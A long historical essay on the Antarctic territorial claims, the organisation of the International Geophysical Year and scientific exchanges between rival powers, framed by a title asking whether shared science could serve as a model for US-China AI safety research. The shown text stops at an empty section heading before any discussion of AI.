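# The International Geophysical Year and the Antarctic Treaty: did shared science lead to the agreement, and could AI safety research do the same?

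## What was in dispute in Antarctica before 1957?

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) was a worldwide programme of coordinated earth and space observation that ran from 1 July 1957 to 31 December 1958. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, ran research stations in Antarctica as part of it. On 1 December 1959 the same twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty, which reserved the continent for peaceful use and set aside the question of who owned it. This sequence suggests that the science may have led to the treaty, and raises the question of whether the United States and China could start in the same way, with joint research on the dangers of artificial intelligence. How much the science contributed depends partly on what the governments were disputing before the IGY began.

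### Seven claims

Antarctica has no native population, and before 1908 no state had drawn a boundary there. By the mid-1940s, seven had done so. Most claimed a sector, a wedge between two lines of longitude that narrows from the coast to the South Pole.

| Claimant state | Sector | Origin of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 20°W to 80°W | Royal Letters Patent of 1908 and 1917 |
| New Zealand | 160°E to 150°W | British order of 1923, made on New Zealand's behalf |
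| France | 136°E to 142°E | Annexation in 1924, extended to the Pole in 1938 |
| Australia | 45°E to 160°E, except the French sector | British order of 1933, made on Australia's behalf |
| Norway | 20°W to 45°E | Proclamation of January 1939 |
| Chile | 53°W to 90°W | Decree of November 1940 |
| Argentina | 25°W to 74°W | Notes and decrees of 1942 to 1946 |

Nobody claimed the wedge between 90°W and 150°W, on the Pacific side. Norway set no northern or southern limit on its claim, probably because it did not want to endorse the sector method, which the Soviet Union was applying in the Arctic. American officials therefore counted the land between the coast Norway claimed and the Pole as unclaimed too.

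The serious dispute was over the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America. Britain, Argentina and Chile all claimed the area from 53°W to 74°W, which contains most of the peninsula. Argentina's whole sector lay inside Britain's. Only two strips at the edges had a single claimant: Britain from 20°W to 25°W, and Chile from 80°W to 90°W.

Britain set out its case in *Application Instituting Proceedings Against the Argentine Republic* (1955), a filing to the International Court of Justice. It relied on landings by its sailors between 1775 and 1843, the whaling licences it had sold, and the magistrate it had sent to Deception Island every summer from 1910 to 1930. The filing presents only Britain's side of the dispute. It also describes a treaty, whose text the two governments agreed in 1914, that would have given Argentina the South Orkney Islands in return for a site for a British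 legation in Buenos Aires. A new Argentine government dropped the deal to save money. Britain cited the draft as proof that Argentina had once accepted British title, though the draft also suggests that London then placed little value on the islands.

Argentina's best argument was the weather station it had run on Laurie Island in the South Orkneys since 1904. According to *Political Meteorology* (Howkins, 2008), the station was the southernmost permanently occupied place in the world for forty years. Argentina and Chile also argued that they had inherited Spanish rights dating from 1493, that the Antarctic Peninsula was a continuation of the Andes, and that they were the nearest countries. One retired Chilean naval officer added that the snow in Patagonia resembled the snow on the Peninsula.

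Such arguments were possible because the law was unsettled. Lawyers generally held that discovery gave a state only a provisional title, which it had to complete by "effective occupation". The few precedents suggested that modest activity might be enough in a remote place. In 1933, for example, the Permanent Court of International Justice upheld Denmark's title to eastern Greenland on that basis. States could still argue about how little activity was enough in Antarctica, and post offices, magistrates and weather readings all became evidence. Howkins quotes Brian Roberts, an Antarctic specialist at the British Foreign Office, who described an active research programme as an essential part of preparing Britain's case for sovereignty. Dodds (2010), in *The 1959 Antarctic Treaty*, calls the rivalry on the Peninsula in the 1940s and 1950s a "science war", in which each country surveyed and mapped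 so that it could announce that its maps were the best. Science in Antarctica was already political when the IGY began, and it had so far worsened the dispute between the three countries on the Peninsula.

Britain, Australia, New Zealand, France and Norway recognised one another's territorial claims in Antarctica. Argentina and Chile acknowledged that each had rights in the region but never agreed on a border between them. No other government recognised any claim.

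### Two powers that claimed nothing

By the Second World War, Americans had explored more of Antarctica than people from any other country, but the United States never made a claim. Its legal position dated from 1924, when Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes declared that discovery, even with a formal act of possession, created no sovereignty unless actual settlement followed. None of the seven claimants had good title by that test. The United States recognised none of their claims and reserved any rights its own explorers might have earned for it.

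In private, the United States was building up its rights to territory in Antarctica. President Roosevelt told the explorer Richard Byrd in 1939 that members of his expedition could drop written claims from aircraft or leave them in cairns. After the war, the US Navy sent about a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier and a submarine, and some 4,700 people to Antarctica in Operation Highjump (1946–47). A smaller expedition, Operation Windmill, followed a year later. Highjump gave the navy practice in polar conditions and strengthened the basis for a possible US claim.

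The United States had practical reasons for keeping that claim in reserve. The Peninsula was the most useful part of the continent, but claiming it would have put the country in conflict with its allies Britain, Argentina and Chile. Claiming the unclaimed Pacific sector would have offended nobody but gained little. In papers that Boggs sent to American policy planners, the State Department added that the government did not want to claim anything until it knew more precisely which areas it might want (Boggs, 1957, *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat (Boggs)*). Officials continued to argue over a formal claim until 1958.

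The Soviet Union took much the same position with less to support it. It had a whaling fleet in Antarctic waters but no base on land. Its historical argument rested on the voyage of Bellingshausen and Lazarev, two Russian naval officers who had sailed round the continent in 1819–21. In June 1950, the Soviet government learned from the press that the United States was discussing Antarctica's future with the seven claimants. It sent a note that month to Washington and to every claimant except Chile, with which it had no diplomatic relations. The note, printed in English as *The Soviet Memorandum on the Antarctic, 1950* (1950), cites the two explorers, whaling, and the value of Antarctic weather observations to the northern hemisphere. It says that the Soviet government would not recognise as legal any decision on Antarctica taken without it, and that it was ready to consider proposals from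 the other governments.

Washington did not reply. Hulley (1950), a State Department official, recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that he had told a British diplomat in July there was no hurry to reply, particularly during the Korean War, and perhaps no need to. He also advised the British not to argue that the Soviet legal case was weak, since that might encourage Moscow to send expeditions.

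The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica*, an intelligence estimate from the IGY period, offers a plausible reason why the Soviet Union did not claim a sector: Moscow preferred the freedom it got from reserving all its rights. A state that neither makes nor recognises claims can put a station wherever its ships and aircraft can reach, but claiming one sector weakens its case for going anywhere else. This reasoning suited the United States equally well, and it gave the two rivals a common interest in open access some years before either said so.

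### Paint, gunfire and a court case

The dispute on the Peninsula began in 1942, when the crew of an Argentine naval transport, the *Primero de Mayo*, painted their national colours on a disused whaling factory on Deception Island and left a notice claiming the region. In January 1943 the crew of a British warship painted over the colours and removed the notice. The *Primero de Mayo* later returned, and its crew repainted them. Britain then decided to occupy the area permanently and set up its first wartime bases in 1944, in Operation Tabarin. Argentina and Chile responded with their own bases, and Howkins counts more than twenty built in and around the Peninsula between 1944 and 1959, some of them American.

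The worst clash came on 1 February 1952 at Hope Bay, near the Peninsula's northern tip. A British civilian party landed from the survey ship *John Biscoe* to rebuild a base that had burned down. Men from the nearby Argentine base fired machine-gun bursts over their heads and forced them back to the ship at gunpoint. Nobody was hurt. The governor of the Falkland Islands telegraphed London that the incident "presumably constitutes an act of war", according to History Today's *A Cold War*. Both governments reacted more calmly. A minister told the House of Commons that the Argentine foreign ministry had immediately explained that its commander had acted in error (Hansard, 1952). The governor went to Hope Bay in a frigate, and the British finished their base. A year later, British authorities dismantled an Argentine and a Chilean base on Deception Island and deported two Argentines under the Falkland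 Islands' immigration law.

No one died in the incident, and the Argentine government disowned its officer within days. The situation was still dangerous because armed men were working a few hundred metres apart, far from anyone with the authority to restrain them, for governments that risked political damage at home if they looked weak.

From 1947 Britain also proposed repeatedly that the International Court of Justice or an arbitrator decide the matter, but Argentina and Chile kept refusing. On 4 May 1955 Britain applied to the Court on its own, filing one case against each country. The Court can hear a dispute between states only if both consent. According to the Court's *Antarctica (United Kingdom v. Chile)*, Chile answered in July that the Court had no jurisdiction, Argentina refused in August, and the judges removed both cases from their list on 16 March 1956 without considering who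 owned the territory.

### Trusteeship and joint rule

The United States had meanwhile tried to settle the dispute by diplomacy, more because of the Cold War than because of Antarctica. Britain was a major European ally, Argentina and Chile had just joined the United States in a defence pact for the Americas, and a public fight among the three was an embarrassment that the Soviet Union could exploit. In 1948 the State Department explored two ways of putting the continent under international administration.

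One proposal was a United Nations trusteeship, under which the seven claimants and the United States would jointly govern Antarctica, subject to UN supervision. If the eight powers designated it a "strategic" trust territory, the terms would go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Otherwise, the terms would need a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. Britain was unenthusiastic because it feared giving the Soviets a way in. The American military objected for the same reason. In *The Secretary of Defense (Forrestal) to the Secretary of State*, Forrestal (1948) wrote that it would be hard to guarantee that "our most probable enemies" took no part in control. Chile objected on grounds of its own sovereignty, and *Rival Claims in Antarctic*, a newspaper report of August 1948, described the scheme as unacceptable there.

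The alternative was a condominium, in which several states share sovereignty over a territory. The same eight countries would merge their claims and govern the continent as a unit, outside the UN trusteeship system. Forrestal could accept this in principle, but he objected that states pooling their claims would tacitly admit that each claim was good enough to include. If the Soviet Union then made even a weak claim to an island or two, the others would have little ground for excluding it. He also insisted that Antarctica should not be demilitarised, though the United States agreed to demilitarise it eleven years later by signing the Antarctic Treaty.

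Britain's foreign secretary told Parliament in November 1948 that his government welcomed the American initiative but was still studying the proposals (Hansard, 1948). Argentina and Chile stopped the condominium. Argentina refused to discuss any scheme that gave up sovereignty. Chile suggested leaving the claims as they were for a period of years. Talks on this idea, known as the Escudero proposal, continued into the mid-1950s without result.

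Both American plans asked the claimants to give up something they cared about in exchange for protection from a rival, the Soviet Union, that had not yet arrived. This was unattractive to Argentina and Chile, whose governments had told their publics that the Peninsula was national soil. The plans also relied on excluding the Soviet Union, which could sail south without permission, and after its note of June 1950 nobody could expect it to accept this.

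A much more modest arrangement did take hold in January 1949, when Britain, Argentina and Chile told one another that they foresaw no need to send warships south of latitude 60°S that season, apart from routine movements. They renewed the statement in the years that followed. This is an example of a confidence-building measure, a limited step, such as exchanging information or observers, that lets rivals learn about each other's conduct before they accept binding limits. Each navy told the others its plans, and each could compare those plans with the ships it saw. None of the three countries gave up any part of its claim. The statement banned nothing and did not cover the men already ashore, so it could not prevent the shooting at Hope Bay.

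### Timeline, 1948–1961

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1948 | The United States proposes a trusteeship and then a condominium; Chile suggests shelving the claims instead |
| January 1949 | Britain, Argentina and Chile exchange their first statement on warships |
| June 1950 | The Soviet Union demands a part in any settlement |
| February 1952 | Argentines fire over a British landing party at Hope Bay |
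| 1952 | The International Council of Scientific Unions endorses the plan for an IGY |
| July 1954 | President Eisenhower decides against announcing an American claim for the time being |
| 4 May 1955 | Britain applies to the International Court of Justice |
| Mid-1955 | Scientists planning the IGY in Antarctica meet in Paris and agree to leave politics aside |
| 16 March 1956 | The Court removes the British cases from its list |
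| 1 July 1957 | The IGY begins |
| 1958 | Scientists form a committee, SCAR, to continue Antarctic research; the United States invites the other eleven countries to negotiate a treaty |
| 31 December 1958 | The IGY ends |
| 15 October 1959 | The treaty conference opens in Washington |
| 1 December 1959 | Twelve countries sign the Antarctic Treaty |
| 23 June 1961 | The treaty enters into force |

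## How was the IGY organised so that rival governments could take part?

Scientists had organised common observations of the polar regions twice before the IGY, in the First Polar Year (1882–83) and the Second (1932–33). The first took place a quarter of a century before Britain drew up the first Antarctic claim. In each Year, several countries sent out parties, mostly to the Arctic, to record the weather, the aurora and the earth's magnetism over the same months. The Depression hampered the second Year, and the Second World War then delayed the archiving and publication of its results (Korsmo 2007, *The Genesis of the International Geophysical Year*). The method survived, and Russian scientists knew it well because they had been prominent in both Years.

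### A dinner in Maryland

The radio engineer Lloyd Berkner proposed a third Polar Year on 5 April 1950, at a dinner at the home of the American physicist James Van Allen in Silver Spring, Maryland. He suggested holding it twenty-five years after the second, instead of waiting fifty. The guest of honour, the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman, pointed out that the sun would be near its peak of activity in 1957–58, which settled the date.

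Berkner had gone to Antarctica with Richard Byrd in 1928–30. After the war he served as executive secretary of the Research and Development Board, which planned research for the American armed services. Korsmo found that the board's panels had looked into every topic of the IGY five to ten years before it began, and that many of their members later sat on IGY committees. The armed services wanted to understand the upper atmosphere because solar storms disrupted long-distance radio. The navy expected to fight in sea ice, and army planners saw the Arctic as the direct route for an attack on the Soviet Union. The services also paid for the California conference that had brought Chapman to the United States.

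Intelligence was another motive. In the same period Berkner was writing a report on science and foreign relations for the State Department. It argued that contact with foreign scientists served American security, and a secret annex added that such contact offered more chances to gather intelligence. American officials knew little about Soviet science, and a public programme might lead Soviet scientists to show what they could do. The research was real, but the intelligence motive helps explain why the American government would pay for a programme that was open to its enemy during the Cold War.

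The proposal then went through scientific channels. A joint commission of the unions for radio science, astronomy and geophysics endorsed it in September 1950 and passed it up to the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), the federation of national academies and international scientific societies. The Danish meteorologist Johannes Egedal argued that observers should work all over the earth, at the equator as well as the poles, and suggested the name International Geophysical Year. ICSU agreed, and in 1952 it set up a special committee to run the programme, known as CSAGI from its French initials. Chapman became president, Berkner vice-president, and the Belgian physicist Marcel Nicolet secretary general. Scientists from 67 countries eventually took part.

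### Rules that asked little of governments

CSAGI was a committee of scientists, and no government belonged to it. This independence was partly formal. Hayton (1960), in *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959*, notes that many of the academies behind ICSU were under full or partial state control, though he thought the council had stayed fairly independent. Because CSAGI's members were not governments, an academy could join without its government signing a treaty or recognising any other government. The United States had no relations with four of the states that formed IGY committees, and that policy later prevented it from hosting a CSAGI assembly, but American scientists could still work in the same programme as scientists from those states.

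Members of CSAGI represented disciplines such as meteorology or oceanography, and the committee grew from five people to thirty as it added fields. This avoided an argument over how many seats each power should have. It also helped that Nicolet was Belgian. Belgium belonged to NATO, so he was hardly neutral in the Cold War, but it claimed no part of Antarctica, and Soviet scientists could send their plans to an office there instead of one in Washington or London.

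Each country paid for its own stations, chose its own staff and supplied them with its own ships, so there was no common budget to fight over. But CSAGI could not make any country deliver, and the Soviet programme came close to failing. Bulkeley (2008), in *Aspects of the Soviet IGY*, found in Russian archives that directors of Soviet institutes had been diverting IGY money to other work. About fifty Soviet stations missed their completion date. Costs were on course to reach about 25 million roubles by 1958, against an original budget of 13 million, and the finance ministry and the scientists blamed each other. Even so, the Soviet Union ran 223 of the world's 2,456 IGY stations, second to the United States, which ran 558. Britain came third with 129.

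A common way of measuring held these separate national programmes together. CSAGI's manuals standardised the observations as far as possible, and its calendar marked certain dates as World Days, when every station would observe more intensively. CSAGI could also call extra observations at short notice. On 24 June 1957, a week before the official opening, a Soviet observatory saw the first signs of a major solar flare. The institute near Moscow that coordinated the Soviet network suggested an Alert. The World Warning Center at Fort Belvoir, an army post outside Washington, called one the next day, and on 30 June it moved stations around the world to the highest level of observation for four days. A Soviet institute and an American army post could cooperate during the Cold War because they had agreed the procedure beforehand and neither had to reveal anything beyond the readings.

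The IGY, strictly defined, covered only collecting and exchanging these measurements, which went to World Data Centres in several countries. Scientists interpreted them in their own institutes, so rivals did not have to share laboratories or agree on conclusions.

The programme also had a fixed end. The American committee had promised Congress that the IGY would finish in 1958 and that it would not ask for more money. The end date presumably also made the programme easier for the claimant states to accept, since allowing foreign stations on land they claimed for eighteen months was a smaller concession than a permanent arrangement. But it caused a problem in 1958, when Soviet scientists, who had lost data by starting late, proposed another year. The Americans could not agree to extend the IGY without breaking their promise to Congress. The two sides settled on a further year of work in 1959,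 which the Americans called International Geophysical Cooperation and the Soviets still called the IGY.

### The Soviet Academy joins late

For its first four years the IGY was a Western project. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not belong to ICSU, and no Soviet scientist attended the early planning meetings. Since the late 1940s, Soviet cultural policy had treated foreign connections as suspect. The geologist Vladimir Belousov, who later helped lead the Soviet IGY, temporarily lost his university lectureship after officials reprimanded him for citing foreign authorities on a par with Soviet ones. Western scientists had also given offence. In 1950 the International Astronomical Union accepted an invitation to meet in Leningrad, but after China entered the Korean War it moved the meeting to Rome over the protests of its Soviet members.

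ICSU first invited the Soviet Academy on 8 September 1952 and sent at least three more invitations in 1953. One of the Academy's departments told its leadership within months that it was in favour, but another did not reply until June 1953. Bulkeley thinks senior figures were reluctant to commit themselves until after Stalin's death in March 1953. The Academy told Chapman on 4 March 1954 that it would take part. At the time, the Soviet Union was also about to join UNESCO, and the Academy was pressing at home for more contact with foreign scientists. The open invitation let the Soviets join once their politics allowed it, but that political change had other causes.

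CSAGI met in Rome from 30 September 1954. The Soviet delegates spent most of the meeting visiting volcanoes and research institutes in southern Italy while they waited for their credentials. They joined the closing session on 4 October, where Belousov announced that the Academy hoped to take part in all of the IGY and to send expeditions to the Arctic and the Antarctic.

He also asked for better representation of large countries. Chapman's colleagues explained that CSAGI did not give seats to countries, but they found a way to give the Soviet Academy two. A scientific union should have nominated the new members. Instead, the Academy told Nicolet whom it was sending, and CSAGI accepted them. CSAGI formally kept its rule against national seats but made an exception for the Soviet Union, whose absence would have left an enormous gap in the observations.

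### Paris, July 1955

The Rome meeting had asked as many nations as possible to work in Antarctica and had listed areas that still needed stations. The Soviet offer to put a station in one of them caused a small crisis in Washington. American policy was to keep the Soviet Union off the continent, and the Operations Coordinating Board, which coordinated Cold War policy, set up a working group to find a way to do so.

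Berkner, who had taken charge of CSAGI's Antarctic planning, worked closely with this group. He aimed to allocate all the stations before the Soviet Academy formally announced an expedition. CSAGI would have to notify every national committee, including the Soviet one, if it held a conference, so in February 1955 he asked for a meeting under another body, the International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics. He wanted to invite only the countries that had already announced Antarctic plans.

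The plan depended on the union's general secretary, the French colonel Georges Laclavère, who was visiting his tea plantation in Assam and did not see the full proposal until April. By then the Soviet Academy had joined his union. On 10 June Laclavère sent Belousov the conference papers and mentioned in passing that Belgium had just announced an expedition. This was an exaggeration, but it hinted that late announcements were welcome. The Academy took the hint. On 29 June it wrote to Nicolet that it would send an expedition, and cabled Laclavère that Belousov would come to Paris. Bulkeley, who interviewed Laclavère in 1990, describes him as loyal to Western interests but mindful that he would have to go on dealing with the Soviets. If that is right, a plan that a Western government wanted failed because of the union's membership rules and one official who took his duties to all members seriously.

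The conference opened on 6 July. The Americans knew about the Soviet letter and had come prepared. They had long planned three stations, including one at the South Pole. Their leader, Laurence Gould, now promised two more, one of them on the Knox Coast, the Soviet Academy's preferred site. Washington had not fully discussed that commitment. Norway pledged a station at the Academy's other choice. Belousov, delayed by visa trouble, arrived on the third day and said that the Soviet Union would build a station at the South Pole. A Chilean delegate, Oscar Pinochet de la Barra, later recalled that the room was silent after this announcement.

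Laclavère and the other delegates told Belousov that the South Pole was already taken, and he agreed to go elsewhere. Some accounts credit him with quick thinking. Bulkeley suspects a bargaining move, because the Academy had not mentioned the South Pole in its letter a week earlier, perhaps deliberately. Belousov also argued for the Knox Coast, then reluctantly accepted two sites deep in the interior. One was near the South Geomagnetic Pole, where the axis of the earth's magnetic field meets the surface, and the other was the Pole of Inaccessibility, the point on the continent furthest from the sea.

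| Site | Who wanted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| South Pole | United States, then the Soviet Union | American station |
| Knox Coast | Soviet Union, then the United States | American station nearby (Wilkes); the Soviet coastal base, Mirny, went about 10° further west |
| Vahsel Bay, Weddell Sea | Britain was considering it; the United States pledged a station | American station on the Weddell Sea (Ellsworth) |
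| Princess Astrid Land | Soviet Union, then Norway | Pledged to Norway |
| South Geomagnetic Pole | Accepted by the Soviet Union | Vostok Station, December 1957 |
| Pole of Inaccessibility | Accepted by the Soviet Union | Temporary station, December 1958 |

The bargain suited both the United States and the Soviet Union. The sectors of six claimants meet at the South Pole, so the American station there touched nearly every claim without depending on any one of them. The Soviets got the hardest sites on the continent, and could boast about them if they succeeded. They needed almost the whole IGY to get to the Pole of Inaccessibility. Their tractor trains reached it on 14 December 1958, and the crew ran a station there for twelve days.

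The planners spread the stations out so that countries wouldn't waste effort by crowding into one area, according to *History of United States Policy in Antarctica* (Reynolds, 1963), a talk by a State Department historian. But this also put foreign stations inside other countries' claims. Australia claimed the land under Mirny and all the Soviet inland stations. Phillip Law, who led Australia's Antarctic expedition, had hoped to reach the coast before the Russians so that he could "welcome" them to Australian territory, but they had already begun building when he arrived.

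### The gentlemen's agreement

Laclavère opened the Paris conference by saying that its purposes were exclusively scientific, and the delegates unanimously passed the Chilean ambassador's resolution to that effect. *Politics at the first Comité Special de l'Année Geophysique Internationale (CSAGI) Antarctic conference* (2009) describes this resolution as itself a political move. Delegates also reported that political interventions kept disturbing the meeting.

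Chile had been unsure whether to attend. One of its generals warned the country's Antarctic commission in May 1955 that a political process was under way beneath the scientific one, and Chile knew that it could not match the larger powers in research. It went because decisions about territory it claimed would otherwise be made in its absence. In Paris, Chile and Argentina asked the conference to state that IGY research had no bearing on sovereignty. Laclavère refused at first, arguing that even a denial would bring politics into a scientific meeting. The two delegations persisted, and Belousov's arrival helped them because other Western delegates now feared that Moscow would use its stations to support a claim.

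Argentina and Chile then accepted the station plans on the condition that these were temporary measures for the IGY and did not change the status of Antarctica or relations between the countries there. This without-prejudice clause let a country take part without giving up its own legal position or accepting another's. The gentlemen's agreement, as the wider understanding became known, was that work done for the IGY would neither strengthen nor weaken anyone's claim.

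Delegates of national scientific committees, some of them diplomats, reached this understanding. No government signed or ratified a text. Paul Daniels, the American diplomat who later negotiated the Antarctic Treaty, nonetheless described it as "a sort of gentleman's agreement" among governments, and they behaved as though it were one. It had no legal force. Hayton, a lawyer writing before the treaty took effect, pointed out that the agreement lapsed with the IGY. In his view, everything a country did in Antarctica from 1 January 1959 again counted in full towards a claim.

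This required far less of the claimants than the American plans of 1948 had. A claimant could let a foreign station stand without treating it as an invasion and tell its public that it had conceded nothing.

Korsmo writes that governments laid aside their arguments over sovereignty so that the science could proceed, which describes their conduct in Antarctica better than their officials' thinking at home. The United States was still putting off a claim, and in January 1956 Admiral Duncan advised the National Security Council to wait and see what the IGY revealed about the continent's resources. Some British officials saw the IGY as a way to find out which parts of their sector were worth keeping, while others hoped that a strong scientific showing would prove Britain's title. Beck's *Fifty years on* quotes the American official Henry Dater, who wrote of his country's Antarctic activities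 in July 1959: "Science is the shield behind which these activities are carried out." The gentlemen's agreement limited how governments could cite a station in support of a claim, but it could not stop them from using what they learned there to decide what to claim later.

### China

The separation of science from politics broke down over China. Chapman wanted the academy of sciences in Beijing to take part. Belousov spent April to early July 1955 in China with a Soviet scientific delegation, returning just before he left for Paris. In September Chapman announced that Beijing was joining, but according to Korsmo, the US State Department encouraged Taiwan to take part and discouraged the mainland. The governments in Taiwan and Beijing each claimed to represent the whole of China.

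Beijing withdrew from the IGY over Taiwan's participation two days before it opened. Despite the Soviet Union's alliance with China, the Soviet committee went ahead with its celebrations on 1 July 1957. The dispute resurfaced a year later at the last CSAGI assembly, in Moscow, when the delegation from Taiwan failed to appear, apparently because it had not received visas. The State Department urged the American scientists to walk out, but the assembly went on after a bitter private argument about who was to blame.

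China's departure did not affect the work in Antarctica, where it had no stations, but it removed a vast area of Asia from a programme meant to cover the globe. The approach that had worked in Paris was little help here. Chile could take part alongside Britain and say that its presence settled nothing about who owned the Peninsula, because membership of the IGY did not depend on ownership. Beijing and Taipei disagreed about who could represent China, and a scientific body that admitted them both had already taken a position on that question.

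## What did the rivals share in Antarctica, and what did they hold back?

The twelve countries in Antarctica worked mostly in parallel during the IGY, but two of them shared a station, and a weather office pooled reports from across the continent. Each winter, one American also lived with the Soviet expedition and one Soviet scientist lived with the Americans.

### Stations by country

*Desarrollo de la Antártica*, a book published in Chile, lists the stations that existed before a rush of building in the southern summer of 1956–57.

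| Country | Stations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12 | Halley Bay, Hope Bay, Port Lockroy |
| Argentina | 8 | Orcadas (on Laurie Island), General Belgrano |
| Chile | 4 | Arturo Prat, Bernardo O'Higgins |
| Soviet Union | 3 | Mirny, Oasis, Pionerskaya |
| Australia | 2 | Mawson, Macquarie Island |
| France | 2 | Dumont d'Urville, Charcot |
| United States | 2 | Little America V, McMurdo |

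Britain, Argentina and Chile had 24 of these 33 stations, mainly because of their dispute over the Peninsula. The IGY shifted the balance as other countries built stations. The United States had seven by the time it began (Lipuma, 2022, *Celebrating the 65th anniversary of the International Geophysical Year*). The Soviet Union pushed inland from Mirny to Vostok and, in February 1958, to Sovetskaya. Australia added Davis, and Belgium, Japan, New Zealand and Norway also set up IGY stations.

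Sources disagree about the total number of stations. Jorgensen's memoir of his year at the South Pole, *Antarctic Recollection*, puts it at more than fifty. *Desarrollo de la Antártica* counts 35 active stations in 1959, the year after the IGY. Some of the difference comes from the dates and some from what each writer counts as an Antarctic station. The table includes Grytviken on South Georgia and the Australian station on Macquarie Island, both at about 54°S and far from the continent. Writers may or may not count short-lived camps, such as the Soviet one at the Pole of Inaccessibility. McMurdo was chiefly an air and supply base, so some writers count six US scientific stations instead of seven.

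### Hallett Station

The United States and New Zealand's joint station stood at Cape Hallett, on the Ross Sea coast. The US Navy had first chosen Cape Adare, further north. *Scientists' Base at Cape Hallett* (The Press, Christchurch, 1956) reported that the Navy changed its mind in December 1956, partly because a large penguin colony at Cape Adare made landing aircraft dangerous. Cape Hallett was also easier for ships to reach and had more room for an airstrip.

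The US Navy brought the supplies to Hallett Station, and scientific leadership alternated between the United States and New Zealand until 1964, according to a later newspaper report, *Hallett Station to be closed*. NZHistory's *New Zealand's contribution to the IGY 1957-58* reports that three New Zealand scientists spent the first winter at Hallett and five wintered at their country's own Scott Base. For 1959 the two governments planned a party of sixteen at Hallett (*U.S. Ships at Hallett*). A fire in March 1964 destroyed the main scientific buildings, and after that Americans used the station only in summer.

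The United States and New Zealand both gained from sharing Hallett Station. It lay inside New Zealand's sector, so New Zealand got scientists onto land it claimed while the Americans provided most of the transport. The Americans got weather reports for their aircraft. *Hallett Station* (2007), a short history on a blog about the American expeditions, gives those reports as the station's purpose and calls Hallett the only international station in Antarctica until France and Italy built one together much later. But the United States and New Zealand were already military allies, so Hallett is weak evidence about what rivals could do together. The United States and the Soviet Union never attempted anything like it during the IGY.

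### The weather centre at Little America

The two powers came closest to joint work at the IGY Antarctic Weather Central, an office at the American base Little America V. Stations around the continent took weather readings on a common schedule and reported them there. Many of the readings came from radiosondes, balloon-borne instruments that radio back temperature, pressure and humidity. Howkins reports that on World Days sixteen stations also tracked balloons by radar to measure the wind at each height. With these reports, the office's staff could work out the weather over the whole continent.

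Meteorologists have an unusually strong reason to pool their data, because one station can record falling pressure but it takes several to show where a storm is and which way it is moving. Rivalry can still prevent sharing, as it did among whalers in the early 1950s. The British weather service in the Falkland Islands broadcast forecasts to the whaling fleet up to three times a day, with Norwegian translations for the crews. The whalers welcomed the forecasts but refused to send in their own readings, because a weather report would have revealed a ship's position to competing companies. The British tried encrypting the reports, with little success. Reporting was less risky for IGY stations, since every national committee already knew where they were.

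Vladimir Rastorguev, a Soviet meteorologist, spent the winter of 1957 at Weather Central, in an American base on ice that New Zealand claimed. He and José Alvarez, an Argentine colleague there, wrote *Description of the antarctic circulation observed from April to November 1957* (1958), which the American National Academy of Sciences published. A note in the journal Polar Record, *I.G.Y. Antarctic Weather Central at “Little America V”* (1959), lists their paper as the first general report of World Data Center A, the American archive for IGY observations.

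Meteorologists who had worked in Antarctica met in Melbourne after the IGY to compare their first results. By then they could describe the basic pattern, in which storms circle the continent at around 60°S and rarely reach the high interior, where the temperature stays roughly constant for about six months of winter. No single country had enough stations to establish this.

### The exchanged scientists

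While Rastorguev was at Little America, Gordon Cartwright of the US Weather Bureau was at Mirny, the main Soviet base. Harry Wexler, the bureau's chief scientist, had chosen him for the post. Cartwright arrived in January 1957 and left in February 1958, according to the Antarctican Society's *Memoirs & Diaries*. Morton Rubin, another American meteorologist, replaced him and kept a diary at Mirny from 12 February 1958 to 7 February 1959. Rubin had earlier helped to set up Weather Central, according to a summary of Cartwright's interview with him (American Meteorological Society's *Morton J. Rubin* (1991)). On the Soviet side, Pavel Astapenko followed Rastorguev to Little America for 1958, so the exchange involved four men in two years.

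The Americans could talk about what they had seen. When Cartwright came home, the Saturday Evening Post, one of the most popular magazines in the United States, gave him a tape recorder and asked him to recall his life before and during his time with the Soviets. It published the resulting article in October 1958. Rastorguev's contribution was also public, but more technical.

Shorter visits added to these contacts. Some Australians boarded the Soviet ship *Ob'* in January 1956, before Mirny had officially opened, and were astonished to see couples dancing as if in a night club. Bulkeley explains that women sailed with the first Soviet expeditions as scientists and crew, but the Soviets did not let them winter ashore. In early 1958 the American icebreaker *Burton Island* called at Mirny for a day. The Soviet scientists who came aboard took more than 400 old American magazines back to their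 base, according to The Press's *Russians in the Antarctic Visit a United States Icebreaker* (1958). That October a Soviet aircraft spent 24 hours at McMurdo, and the Soviet leader, Yevgenii Tolstikov, discussed inland conditions with the Americans (The Press's *Antarctic Research* (1958)).

The exchange of wintering scientists then lapsed. It resumed only around the beginning of 1960, when the American seismologist Gilbert Dewart was at Mirny and the Soviet scientist Yevteyev was on his way to McMurdo (The Press' *Russian Scientist For Antarctic* (1960)). The exchange was therefore suspended for most of 1959, when the twelve governments finished negotiating the Antarctic Treaty and signed it. Any trust it had already built may have helped, but the diplomats did not need the exchange to be running to reach agreement.

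### What a guest could and could not learn

A meteorologist who lived at Mirny for thirteen months could learn things of some use to the US government. He could count the men, watch the ships unload, see what vehicles and aircraft the base had, and judge how well his hosts coped with the cold. He would very probably have noticed any heavy weapons, or any part of the base that he could not enter.

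A visitor would have learned less from seeing servicemen. A Soviet guest at an American base would have met many whose job was to keep the generators running. A US Navy construction battalion built the American stations at McMurdo and the South Pole, and naval crews flew the aircraft. Servicemen and civilian scientists also lived together at Ellsworth, on the Weddell Sea, where Mystic Seaport's guide to polar books describes extreme tensions between them.

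An exchanged scientist also saw mainly one base. Vostok was about 1,450 km inland from Mirny, and getting there took a tractor train across a plateau more than 3,000 metres high. He was a guest and, unlike the inspectors the treaty later allowed, had no right to go where his hosts did not take him. He also could not learn at Mirny whether the Soviet government meant to claim territory after the IGY, or how its armed forces would use the measurements.

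The Americans also followed Soviet work in print. From February 1958 the US Department of Commerce published a weekly digest called *Soviet Bloc International Geophysical Year Information* (1958), and at least one issue is in the CIA's declassified files.

### From Vostok to the World Data Centres

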